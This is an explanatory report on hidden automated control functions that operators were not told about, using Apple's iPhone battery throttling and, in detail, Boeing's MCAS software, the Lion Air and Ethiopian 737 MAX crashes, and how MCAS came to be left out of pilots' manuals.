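# Hidden automated control functions: when operators are not told what their systems do

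## What a hidden control function is

A hidden control function is a part of an automated system that changes what the system does without a command from the operator, and that nobody has told the operator about. Such functions have turned up in aircraft, share-trading software, power grids, trains and AI services. The best-documented is MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX that Boeing left out of the pilots' manual. Most research on the problem comes from human factors, the study of how people and machines work together.

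In January 2017, for example, Apple released iOS 10.2.1, an iPhone operating system update that quietly added a function to stop phones with ageing batteries from shutting down without warning. According to MacRumors' *What to Know About Apple Slowing Down iPhones to Prevent Unexpected Shutdowns* (2018), the function checks the phone's internal temperature, the battery's charge and its impedance (roughly, how hard it is to draw current from it). If the readings meet certain criteria, it caps the performance of components such as the main processor and the graphics processor. A month after the release, Apple reported far fewer shutdowns, but some owners' phones had become slow for no reason they could see. A new battery would restore the phone's speed, as Apple explained that December in a letter that MacRumors (2017) published, but owners who did not know that the battery's condition could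 slow the processor had little reason to suspect the battery. Apple itself had at first attributed that autumn's complaints to other causes.

### Trigger, authority, indication and override

The iPhone slowdown is an automated control function, a part of a system that changes what the system does without a command from the operator at that moment. The operator is the person who runs the system and is responsible for stepping in when it goes wrong, such as a pilot, a train driver or an engineer in a grid control room. Aviation rules often call an airline an operator, but this report does not. A phone's owner is an operator only in a limited sense, but the parts of the function are easy to see on a phone.

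The trigger is the condition that makes the function act, which on the iPhone was a combination of temperature, charge and impedance. The function's authority is how far and how often it may change the system's output, which on the iPhone meant capping processing speed. An indication is a light, message or other sign that the function is acting or has failed, and an override is the action by which the operator stops or reverses it. The iPhone function had a trigger and authority from the start, but the indication and override came late. AnandTech's *Apple Issues Updated Statement On Battery Ageing* records that Apple's letter promised an update in early 2018 that would let users see whether the battery was affecting performance. Users could reverse the slowdown once iOS 11.3 was released, according to Tech.co's *France Fines Apple $27 Million for Slowing Old iPhones*. Until then, owners could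 not go back to the earlier software, and Mobile World Live reports that the French consumer authority found many had to buy a new battery or phone.

A function is hidden if nobody has told the operator that it exists, what triggers it, or what it does, whatever the reason. Missing any one of the three is enough. For example, a protection is hidden from a pilot who has been told that it exists but not what triggers it.

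How much a hidden control function matters depends a good deal on its authority, meaning how far it can move what it controls. A function that slows a phone is a nuisance, but one that can move an aircraft's control surfaces may leave the crew seconds to respond. How often the function acts also matters. An operator can undo a single small push without learning its cause, but if the function acts again after each correction, the operator has to keep correcting it until somebody works out the cause or finds the override.

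### What an operator's model is for

Operators do not read control software. A pilot's knowledge of an aircraft comes from the manual, from courses, from the simulator, from flying it, and from the displays that show what it is doing at the moment. Out of all this the pilot forms an operator's model, a set of beliefs about what the system will do next. (Psychologists say "mental model".)

Operators' sources of knowledge about a system do not substitute for one another very well. The British psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a much-cited short paper on process plants and flight decks, argued that working knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback on whether one's actions succeeded. People taught about a process in a classroom, without practical exercises, will not understand or remember much of it. Retrieval also depends on frequency of use, so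 knowledge of a function that rarely acts is hard to recall. A protective function may never act during a pilot's whole career, in which case the pilot cannot learn about it from experience. A simulator could teach it, but only if the simulator includes the function and the instructor knows to call it up. Bainbridge pointed out that instructors cannot simulate unknown faults or teach the unknown properties of a system. A hidden function is an unusual case of this problem, because somebody does know about it, or once did.

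The more obvious of the model's two uses is prediction. Bainbridge wrote that a person who monitors an automatic system needs to know what its correct behaviour should be. The *Ironies* in her title are partly that the designer automates the process because the human is unreliable, then leaves the same human to monitor it and take over when conditions become abnormal. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which returns to her argument, says that people who monitor a system without skill would not know what they were looking at, or for, and would be useless if they had to take over.

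Operators also use the model to choose a remedy after a prediction has failed. An unexpected movement may come from a broken sensor, the operator's own earlier input, or a function working as designed, and each may need a different response. If the function is missing from the model, the operator will choose among the remaining explanations. This happened to iPhone owners who bought a new phone when they needed a new battery.

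A maker can argue that operators need only a procedure, not an explanation, because the cause of a symptom doesn't matter if one remedy works for every cause. This is a serious argument and probably right in some systems, but it assumes that the symptom looks much the same whatever its cause, and that the operator will recognise it in time. Bainbridge doubted that procedures were enough, because they cannot cover every possibility and the organisation counts on the operator to fill the gaps. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence.

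### How a function becomes hidden

Functions go missing from operators' models by several routes, and each needs a different repair.

Sometimes nobody wrote the function down. It exists only in the code or the wiring and in the memory of the people who built it, so an operator could read every document without finding it. In other cases, engineers describe the function in design papers and regulators see it in a certification file, but somebody else decides what the operator's manual should contain. That decision depends largely on whether the function is classified as new or an extension, and as minor or hazardous. A function classified as a small extension of something familiar is unlikely to seem to need its own page. The iPhone slowdown was hidden from the phone's owners in roughly this way, although Apple's engineers knew what they had built.

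Pilots may also not be told about a function that the manufacturer has described properly, because airlines decide how much of the manufacturer's material to teach, and training hours cost money. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) reports remarks from managers who run airline training. One complained that manufacturers were building systems that took more time to teach than the airlines had. Another explained that the course covered a certain number of basic modes and that pilots learned the rest "on the line", meaning on working flights. Pilots are unlikely to learn about a function this way if it rarely acts.

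Operators have been told about some functions but cannot see them at work. Strictly, these are not hidden, but the effect is much the same when they act. Bainbridge described how automatic control can camouflage a failure by correcting for it, so that the instruments show no trend until the process is beyond control. She concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

Lastly, an organisation can forget about a control function it built. The people who wrote it leave and the need for it passes, but the code stays in place and can still be triggered. This makes it harder for the operator to get help, because the expert they would normally call does not know about the function either.

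A function can become hidden in any of these ways without anyone intending to deceive. Defeat devices, which reduce a vehicle's emissions only while they detect an emissions test, must stay secret to work, as must backdoors, which are concealed ways around a system's access controls. But the iPhone function would have prevented just as many shutdowns if every owner had known about it.

Failing to tell users what a product does can be an offence even if the company did not intend to shorten the product's life. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2017), Apple denied ever intentionally shortening the life of a product. The French authority did not need to prove otherwise. Jones Day's *Apple Settles with French Authorities over €25 Million Fine* (2020) explains that the authority objected to Apple's failure to inform users, not to the reduced performance. Under French law, this failure was a misleading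 commercial practice by omission, and Apple settled for €25 million.

### Automation surprise and what pilots know

Operators tend to discover a gap in their mental model of a system through an automation surprise, when the system does something they did not expect. Sarter, Woods and Billings set out the idea in a 1997 handbook chapter, and Woods and Sarter summarised the evidence a year later. In their account, the potential for surprise is greatest when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, the user's mental model has gaps, and the machine gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. A function that operators have not been told about meets the first two conditions by definition, and it meets the third if it also lacks an indication.

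Woods and Sarter also found that crews generally noticed the mismatch from the aircraft's odd behaviour, such as flying through its target altitude without levelling off, rather than from their displays. By then there might not be enough time to recover.

Most automation surprises end harmlessly. De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise* and found that a pilot experienced about three a year. Fewer than 10 percent of the cases they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. These findings rely on pilots' own reports, so they leave out any surprises the pilots didn't notice.

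Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested what 20 airline pilots knew about the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, rather than relying on what pilots remembered being puzzled by. The system is a set of computers that can steer the aircraft along a planned route and control its speed and height. Fourteen of the pilots had line experience on the type and averaged about 1,000 hours in cockpits with this sort of automation. The other six were about to finish their training on the aircraft. Each pilot flew a simulated trip of about 60 minutes from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor acting as both the second pilot and air traffic control.

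The researchers had already gathered reports of difficulties from 135 pilots, 28 of them about mode changes that nobody had commanded, and had watched ten crews in training. They used this material to design probes for the simulated flight. Some were events, such as the failure of a radio signal during the approach, and others were questions they asked the pilots at quiet moments while the simulation ran.

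Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. Many more had trouble when Sarter and Woods asked, just before departure, how to abandon the take-off at 40 knots. On this aircraft the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers by itself, drives the engines to take-off power until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. If a pilot pulls the levers back before then without disconnecting the autothrottle, it moves them forward again. Sixteen of the 20 described a procedure that left the autothrottle connected. Of the four who disconnected it straight away, one thought this was standard procedure and did not know what it prevented.

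Other probes went no better:

- Five pilots could name the two most important autothrottle indications of the take-off run, and only one could predict the whole sequence.
- If a pilot commands too steep a climb in one mode, the system switches by itself to another mode to keep the airspeed safe. Eleven of the 20 could not say what would happen, and five of those had line experience.
- Asked how to get out of the automatic approach mode once it had captured the landing beams, as they might have to if a controller needed them to avoid other traffic, seven pilots knew no method at all. Another seven offered at least one method that would not have worked.
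- When the signal that guides the descent failed, its pointer vanished from the display in front of the pilots. Some took several minutes to notice.

Sarter and Woods blamed that last delay on "cueing by absence", the practice of signalling a problem by removing something from view.

Several pilots were surprised by what they did not know. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suspected that pilots overestimated their understanding of the system. They compared their results with an earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots, in which only about a fifth of those with more than a year on the aircraft admitted that there were modes they did not understand. The comparison is loose because the survey covered different pilots on a different aircraft. The experiment was also small, the pilots were volunteers, and for the aborted take-off they only described what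 they would do. Two said they would hold the levers back by hand, which might have worked, but the researchers doubted that a pilot who did not expect the levers to move would be ready to hold them.

However, these were standard features of a common airliner, and nobody had kept them from the pilots, so disclosure is clearly not enough. If pilots fail to absorb so much of what is open to them, telling them about one more obscure function may achieve little, and a manufacturer might fairly worry about burying the important pages of the manual under unimportant ones. But disclosure can still help. Three of the pilots who had left the autothrottle connected realised their omission as soon as the question of disconnecting it came up. That is a small number, but a checklist or a colleague can prompt a pilot in the same way if somebody in the cockpit has heard of the function.

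## How MCAS worked and what the crews met in flight

### The tail, the trim and the angle of attack

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could move the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail that helps set whether an aircraft's nose points up or down. On the 737, the whole stabilizer pivots. Hinged panels called elevators run along its rear edge, and pulling back on the control column moves them and raises the nose.

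Holding the column back for long is tiring, so pilots trim the aircraft by adjusting the stabilizer until the aircraft keeps its attitude without a pull on the column. Switches on each control wheel run an electric motor that moves the stabilizer, and two trim wheels on the console between the pilots turn whenever it moves. Pilots can also move the stabilizer by turning those wheels by hand. Two cutout switches behind the thrust levers disconnect the motor, which stops automatic trim but also disables the pilots' own electric trim.

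The stabilizer turns through about 17 degrees, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian inquiry into the first MAX crash. A cockpit indicator shows the stabilizer's position in units of one degree, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim. A few units matter a great deal because the elevators can offset only a limited amount of mistrim.

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift. The 737 MAX measures the angle with two small vanes, one on each side of the nose, that swing to line up with the airflow.

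Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than the previous 737 had, in redesigned housings. During preliminary design, Boeing's tests and analysis showed that the new engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing responded by changing the aerodynamics and adding MCAS, which trimmed the nose down in those conditions so that the pilot would have to pull harder to raise it further. Boeing first designed MCAS for the middle of the speed range and later extended it to lower speeds.

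### What the function did, step by step

MCAS was software in the aircraft's two flight control computers. Its inputs were the angle of attack, the airspeed, the Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound), the flap setting, how fast the nose was pitching up or down, and whether the aircraft was in the air. It activated when the autopilot was off, the flaps (the panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing) were fully in, and the angle of attack was above a threshold that varied with Mach number.

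Once triggered, MCAS ran the stabilizer nose-down at the faster of the motor's two automatic speeds. The size of the movement, up to a limit of 2.5 degrees, depended on the angle of attack and the Mach number but not on the stabilizer's existing position. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), later listed this as a separate safety issue because several movements could add up to more than the crew could counter with the elevators.

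In a real approach to a stall, the angle of attack would then fall and MCAS would return the stabilizer to where it had started. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with their trim switches. But releasing a switch also reset the function, and if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS moved the nose down again. KNKT traced this behaviour to an assumption that crews would use the switches to restore neutral trim completely, so that each new movement would start from a safe position. But any use of the switches triggered the reset, even a brief tap that restored almost none of the trim.

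This cycle would end on its own only if the measured angle came down. A faulty sensor could keep it high for a whole flight, and MCAS had no check for this. Only one of the two computers ran MCAS on any flight, and it used only the vane on its own side of the nose. The left computer ran it on the first flight after the aircraft powered up, and the two then alternated between flights. One bad vane could therefore trigger MCAS on one flight, even though the other vane was working, and have no effect on the next.

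### How it differed from Speed Trim

MCAS was an extension of Speed Trim, an older function that 737 pilots already knew and that also moves the stabilizer while a pilot is flying by hand. Speed Trim lowers the nose if the aircraft slows below the speed for which the pilots have trimmed it, and raises the nose if the aircraft speeds up. It works most often during take-off, climb and go-around (an abandoned landing), so a 737 pilot is used to seeing the trim wheels turn by themselves.

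The automatic trim runs faster with the flaps out than with the flaps in, but MCAS used the faster speed with the flaps in. KNKT and its partners tried both functions in Boeing's engineering simulator in December 2018 and found that MCAS with flaps in looked much like Speed Trim with flaps out, and ran at the same rate. A pilot who glanced at the turning trim wheels had little to tell the two apart. MCAS also had no light of its own. Boeing rejected that idea, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

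On every 737, switches at the base of the control column normally interrupt any trim that opposes the pilot, so pulling back stops the stabilizer from moving nose-down. MCAS had to trim nose-down while a pilot was pulling towards a stall, so on the MAX Boeing changed the switching on the first officer's side to disable the interruption while MCAS was active. A pilot would naturally pull back if the nose dropped, but this no longer stopped the trim when MCAS was commanding it.

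### Two activations in numbers

The flight recorder from the first crash shows how fast MCAS moved the stabilizer. During one activation, the stabilizer went from 6.1 to 3.8 units in about ten seconds, and during a later one it went from 5.4 to 3.4 units in eight. That is 0.23 to 0.25 degrees a second, so a full movement of 2.5 degrees takes about ten seconds.

If the stabilizer starts at 6.1 units and the pilot pulls the column but does not trim, one full MCAS activation moves it to 3.6 units. If the pilot then taps the trim switch too briefly to change anything, MCAS activates again five seconds later and moves the stabilizer another 2.5 degrees, to 1.1 units. The whole sequence takes about 25 seconds. On the first accident flight, the aircraft began to descend rapidly at about 1.5 units. The setting at which this happens would vary with speed and with how hard the pilot pulled, but two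 activations were enough to reach that range.

In the simulator, the investigators needed significant force to keep the aircraft level after one MCAS activation. After two activations with no correction, one participant described the control column as "too heavy".

### The flight that landed

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air's aircraft PK-LQP, which had been showing faults in its speed and altitude displays for days. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high. That evening the aircraft left for Jakarta as flight 043.

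The captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started as the nose lifted for take-off and continued until the flight ended. The aircraft's computers also use the angle of attack to calculate speed and altitude, so the captain's readings were lower than the first officer's, and warnings of the disagreement appeared. When the crew retracted the flaps, the stabilizer moved nose-down for ten seconds.

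Nobody had told this crew that MCAS existed. They countered the movement with their trim switches, but it came back, and after several rounds they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain used the cutout switches to cut power to the electric stabilizer trim. When he restored it, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut it off again. The crew ran three checklists, including the one for a runaway stabilizer, meaning one that moves without command. They flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand.

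Their success showed that a crew could stop MCAS without knowing what it was, using the remedy Boeing had expected pilots to use. But MCAS activated several times before they found it, and what they had learned did not reach the next crew. The captain reported the speed and altitude warnings and a light for the system that gives the column its artificial feel. KNKT found no mention in the log of the continuous stick shaker or the runaway stabilizer checklist. Overnight, an engineer in Jakarta flushed part of the air-pressure system and cleaned an electrical connector. Both systems passed their tests, and he released the aircraft.

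### Lion Air 610

The same aircraft took off again at about 6.20 the next morning, bound for Pangkal Pinang with 189 people aboard. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the speed and altitude warnings followed. The first officer asked the controller what altitude the radar showed. The question was reasonable, but it was a poor check because the altitude on a controller's screen almost certainly comes from the aircraft's own instruments.

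The captain called for the memory items for unreliable airspeed, the first checklist steps, which pilots learn by heart. The crew retracted the flaps, and the stabilizer moved nose-down for ten seconds. As the aircraft lost height, the captain asked for the flaps to be extended again. The crew had no way of knowing that this removed one of the conditions MCAS needed to activate, and MCAS stayed inactive for about two minutes. The stabilizer still made some automatic nose-down movements of a second or two, probably from Speed Trim.

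The flaps were then retracted, with no discussion of it on the voice recorder. MCAS acted as soon as they were fully in, and it trimmed the nose down 21 times over the next five minutes. The captain trimmed back up each time, usually bringing the stabilizer to 5 units or more. Meanwhile the first officer struggled to find the airspeed checklist, read it aloud once he had found it, and answered the controller's repeated heading changes. The captain also called an engineer who was travelling on board into the cockpit.

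In one simulator exercise, crews left the flaps at the take-off setting, completed the airspeed and altitude checklists and returned to Jakarta without significant difficulty. A pilot who knew that MCAS worked only with the flaps retracted would have had a good reason to leave them extended. The crew of flight 610 had unknowingly stopped MCAS by extending the flaps, but then retracted them, which allowed it to activate again.

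At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over for a while. In the voice recording extracts that KNKT published, the captain does not mention the trimming he had been doing. The first officer trimmed too, but in shorter bursts, and each MCAS activation left the stabilizer trimmed further nose-down.

| Local time | Movement | Stabilizer afterwards | First officer's pull |
|---|---|---|---|
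| 06:31:00 | Automatic, nose-down, 8 seconds | 3.4 units | |
| 06:31:08 | First officer, nose-up, 1 second | 3.5 units | |
| 06:31:15 | MCAS, nose-down, about 3 seconds | 2.9 units | 65 lb (29 kg) |
| 06:31:19 | First officer, nose-up, 4 seconds | 3.4 units | |
| 06:31:27 | MCAS, nose-down, 8 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 lb (37 kg) |
| 06:31:36 | First officer, nose-up, 2 seconds | 1.3 units | |
| 06:31:43 | MCAS, nose-down, 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 lb (42 kg) |

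For part of this minute the captain was on the radio, asking controllers to keep other traffic clear because he could not tell how high he was. The first officer exclaimed that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain answered, "it's ok". The aircraft hit the Java Sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing everyone on board.

Boeing had assumed that crews would recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer, but MCAS moved the stabilizer intermittently. It ran for some seconds, stopped as soon as the pilot used the trim switch, and stayed inactive for five seconds afterwards, so the captain's trimming appeared to work every time. He knew that Speed Trim moved the trim wheels for harmless reasons and that a runaway was supposed to keep moving them, but the movement he encountered did not fit either very well.

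### The November bulletin and Ethiopian 302

Boeing issued a bulletin to 737 MAX pilots in early November 2018, and the FAA followed on 7 November with an emergency directive that expanded the flight manual's runaway stabilizer procedure to cover a false angle-of-attack reading. According to the NTSB's summary, the new text described effects that pilots might notice, such as growing nose-down forces from repeated trim inputs. The procedure required pilots to move the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

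Neither the bulletin nor the directive named MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure discussed this omission under the heading "Omitting MCAS" in its chapter on the response to the crash. Pilots who had read only these two documents therefore knew a symptom, one cause and a remedy, but not that their aircraft had a separate function that produced the symptom by design. This came close to testing the argument that operators need only a procedure.

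On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people aboard. Shortly after lift-off, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees higher than the right vane's. The captain's stick shaker started, his speed and altitude readings fell below the first officer's, and a Master Caution light came on. The crew reported a "flight control problem" to air traffic control, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

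After the crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain reversed only part of this. Five seconds after he had finished, MCAS acted again, and this time he cancelled the whole movement, but the earlier mistrim remained. The pilots discussed the cutout switches and then moved them to CUTOUT, so they had recognised the right procedure after two activations, sooner than the crew of flight 043. (Accounts that give four activations for this flight include a command that came while the motor had no power and moved nothing.)

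Cutting the power stopped MCAS but left the stabilizer in its nose-down position. The pilots had to keep pulling on the column and could trim only by turning the wheels by hand. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief nose-up trim inputs that moved the stabilizer, which means the electric power was back on. The pilots could use their trim switches again, but MCAS could also use the motor again. Five seconds later the stabilizer moved nose-down, and the aircraft dived into the ground. Nobody survived, and three days later the FAA grounded the 737 MAX.

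It is hard to say how much the omission of MCAS mattered here. The directive had told pilots to leave the power off, so the crew had been warned against the step that proved fatal, regardless of what they knew about the software. But a pilot who understood MCAS would have known that it would activate again five seconds after a brief touch of the trim switch, and would have had a strong reason to use the switches for as long as possible, both before cutting the power and after restoring it. The procedure alone was less help to a crew whose aircraft was already out of trim and who could not follow it comfortably.

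### Many alerts and a missing one

All three crews had to find the stabilizer problem among other warnings, most of which came from a single false angle of attack reading. That reading set off the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude disagreement warnings before MCAS had moved the stabilizer. The unreliable airspeed checklist was the obvious and sensible choice, but it did not deal with the stabilizer.

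Boeing's safety tests had not combined an unwanted MCAS movement with the other alerts that a failed sensor can trigger. In the simulator, engineers moved the stabilizer directly without simulating a sensor failure. The test pilots saw the trim wheels turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop, but they had no stick shaker or disagreeing instruments to deal with. In September 2019 the NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, including how fast, had not adequately accounted for several alerts at once. AINonline's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they ...".

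The NTSB also drew on research finding that competing alerts can exceed a person's mental capacity and narrow their attention, so that they respond late or in the wrong order. It compared the two crashes with the loss of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, in which a series of failure messages did not help the crew to identify blocked airspeed probes. Flight 043 landed despite having the same false reading and much the same alerts as the two flights that crashed, which shows that the failure was recognisable. But the NTSB pointed out that none of the three crews responded as the safety assessment assumed, and an assessment that relies on a prompt and correct response needs most crews to respond that way.

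The AOA DISAGREE alert would have pointed to a problem with the angle-of-attack vanes. It was meant to appear on both pilots' displays when the two vanes' readings differed by at least 10 degrees for ten seconds. The alert had been standard on new 737s since 2006, and Boeing intended it to be standard on the MAX. But the supplier's software linked it to an optional angle-of-attack gauge, so it worked only if the airline had chosen the gauge. About 20 percent of airlines had. Lion Air had not, so the alert did not appear on PK-LQP even though the readings differed by 21 degrees.

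Boeing discovered the error in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. It decided that the missing message did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for a software update in 2020. After the Lion Air crash, a Boeing review board reached the same conclusion about safety, though the company brought the update forward. Boeing reasoned that the message gave only supplementary information and that its checklist did not ask pilots to do anything. Both points are true, and in flight the message might have been just one more alert for a crew that already had too many. But it might have helped most on the ground after flight 043, when an engineer was looking for the cause of faults in the speed and altitude readings and had no message pointing him to the new sensor.

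### Maintenance and the crews' part

The false reading on the Lion Air aircraft came from a miscalibrated replacement sensor. Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, had introduced the error in 2017 when it overhauled the sensor after a failure on another aircraft. Each sensor contains two separate devices that measure the vane's angle, so comparing their readings might have revealed a fault in one. But investigators found that if a technician left a piece of test equipment in the wrong mode, both devices could acquire the same error and the sensor would still pass its final test.

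The airline's maintenance organisation could have caught the sensor error in Denpasar. The recommended test equipment was not available there, so the engineer used an approved alternative, which meant moving the vane to three positions and checking the reading at each. He did not record the readings. He later gave investigators photographs of the test, but some showed a different aircraft, and another predated the sensor's arrival. With KNKT's approval, Boeing and the NTSB later tried the alternative test on a sensor with a deliberate error of about 33 degrees and easily detected the error. If the engineer had done the test properly, the aircraft would probably not have flown with that sensor.

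KNKT also criticised the crew of flight 610. Its contributing factors, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, include weaknesses in manual flying, in running checklists and in communication between the pilots. Instructors had noted such problems in training, and the first officer's record included difficulty controlling the aircraft by hand and a missed checklist. But KNKT also named the difficulty of the situation as a cause, listing the repeated MCAS activations, the alerts and the radio traffic. A stronger crew might have saved the aircraft, as the crew on its previous flight had, but airlines will always have some crews that are weaker, tired or unwell, and a safe design has to allow for them.

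Investigators disagree about how much weight to give MCAS and the crew's actions in the Ethiopian crash. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS due to a false angle-of-attack reading, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. Key.Aero reported that the American and French investigators both questioned the report's findings. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments because the Ethiopians had left them out, and the NTSB (2023) repeated a month later that the inquiry had paid too little attention to human performance. John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked for Airbus, made a similar criticism in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, saying the inquiry should have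 explored more fully why the crew "failed to take meaningful action". That question matters even if MCAS was the main cause, because the crew reached for the right switches and then had some reason to reverse the decision.

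## How MCAS was classified and left out of the manuals

Boeing's manual and training material for 737 MAX pilots mentioned MCAS until March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft. Boeing then asked the FAA for permission to remove the references, and the FAA agreed. By that time Boeing had classified MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, a description that helped keep pilots' training short. It had also rated the danger of an unwanted MCAS movement, and that rating relied on pilots recognising the movement within seconds.

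The main evidence for these decisions comes from internal Boeing records that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, judged Boeing harshly but quoted the records at length and included much of Boeing's reply.

### Training levels and a promise to airlines

A pilot who moves from one variant of an aircraft to another takes differences training, which covers only what has changed. The FAA grades this training from Level A to Level E. Level A is for changes that pilots should be aware of but that have little effect on how the systems work. Pilots only need to read a bulletin or highlighted pages of a manual, and they are not tested. Level B is for changes that slightly alter procedures. Pilots learn about them from a lecture, video or computer course, then take a test. Level E requires a full flight simulator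 or the aircraft itself.

Levels C and D lie in between. The *Operational Evaluation Report* (2021) from ANAC, Brazil's aviation regulator, uses the same scale in its training rules for the 737. For example, some Level C training requires a cockpit-like device with the controls and displays that are new to the pilot. Level D applies to flight training for go-arounds with an alternative flap setting, including one with an engine failure.

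Boeing wanted pilots of the previous model, the 737 Next Generation (NG), to need no more than Level B training for the MAX. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee that this was a "design objective". In December 2011 Boeing agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million for every MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the NG and the MAX interchangeably. If the FAA required simulator training or more than ten hours of training, Boeing would also reimburse Southwest's direct training costs beyond the first ten hours.

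Simulators were also scarce. In January 2020, American Airlines had one MAX simulator for its 4,200 Boeing 737 pilots. Giving each two-pilot crew a single four-hour session would have taken 8,400 hours, nearly a year of running the simulator day and night.

In July 2014, before the FAA had decided the matter, Boeing announced in a press release that 737 NG pilots would not need a simulator course for the MAX. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally settled on Level B training, a computer course that it later estimated pilots could finish in about two hours.

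It was reasonable to want the two aircraft to handle alike, because a pilot who flies both in the same week is then less likely to make mistakes. Boeing told Southwest that MCAS would make the MAX handle like the 737-800, an NG variant. But Boeing had promised a training level years before it finished the design, so anyone who later described a change as significant might add to the programme's cost.

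### The plan to call MCAS an addition to Speed Trim

On 4 May 2013 Teal sent senior engineers a list of 14 open issues on the MAX. One was keeping differences training to 16 hours or less at Level B. His concerns included an autopilot change that adding MCAS had made necessary.

On 21 May a team working on the MAX raised the function's name as an issue in a Boeing database for tracking open items. The entry began, "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", and listed changes to manuals, training and maintenance manuals. The team recommended that Boeing look into deleting the name MCAS and covering the function under "revised speed trim".

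The team chose a compromise, which one member summarised in an email on 7 June. Boeing employees would keep using the name MCAS internally but describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim. The member wrote that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". The team also agreed to make its presentation to the European regulator consistent with this description.

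Before adopting the plan, the team presented it to an authorized representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf and is supposed to look after the FAA's interests. The representative agreed to the plan.

These records show the team deciding to keep the name, as Boeing told the committee in 2020, but the team's manager seems to have accepted the whole plan, including describing MCAS differently outside the company. The committee conceded that no senior officials had attended the meeting and that the episode might not mean much in isolation. It took the plan seriously because Boeing then followed it. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, was still calling MCAS an extension of Speed Trim in written answers after the committee's October 2019 hearing.

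The wording mattered to pilots as well as regulators, because a pilot who reads about revised speed trim may reasonably assume that the trim wheels will behave much as they did before.

Boeing told at least one airline about MCAS. In July 2014 Mark Forkner, a Boeing technical pilot who worked on the MAX's manuals and training, gave Southwest a 75-page presentation with a colleague. Two slides described how MCAS would automatically move the stabilizer nose-down when the angle of attack passed a threshold, near a stall and outside normal flight. The committee found that this information did not reach Southwest's MAX pilots. The slides also described a much weaker version of MCAS than the one those pilots would fly with.

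### Two decisions on 30 March 2016

Boeing first designed MCAS for fast, tight manoeuvres that airline flights hardly ever involve. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing's engineers proposed extending MCAS to those speeds and raising its limit to 2.5 degrees.

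The leaders of the MAX programme met in Everett, Washington, on the morning of 30 March 2016 to consider the proposal. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the programme's general manager, approved the redesign. The committee's timeline lists the approval at 8:00.

At 11:16 the same morning, Forkner, by then the 737's chief technical pilot, emailed an official in the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group in Seattle, which assesses how much training pilots need. He asked for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. He described it as "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that pilots would not notice it, and said it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official did not know about the redesign and granted the request.

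Forkner's description fit the original MCAS better than the new one. But with a working sensor, the new version would normally act only near a stall, which airline flights rarely approach. The email described MCAS working as designed. Pilots also need a manual when something fails, and a false angle-of-attack reading could make MCAS act during an ordinary climb.

The committee was unable to interview Forkner and could not establish whether he knew about the redesign when he wrote. Teal and Leverkuhn both thought somebody should have told the technical pilots, but neither was certain anybody had. Leverkuhn had not known that Forkner would make the request, and Teal could not recall whether he himself had known.

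The timing is suspicious, but one group at Boeing may have changed MCAS while another was still relying on the old description. That would clear Forkner of hiding the redesign, but it would still reflect poorly on Boeing's procedures, because nobody had to check the description against the current design before asking to delete MCAS from the manuals.

In January 2017 Forkner also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the differences tables, which list what has changed between variants. By then Boeing had given its technical pilots an internal award for helping to develop the Level B training. In June 2017, after certification, Forkner talked one airline out of requiring simulator training for its MAX pilots. He later boasted in a message to a colleague that such efforts had saved Boeing "a sick amount" of money.

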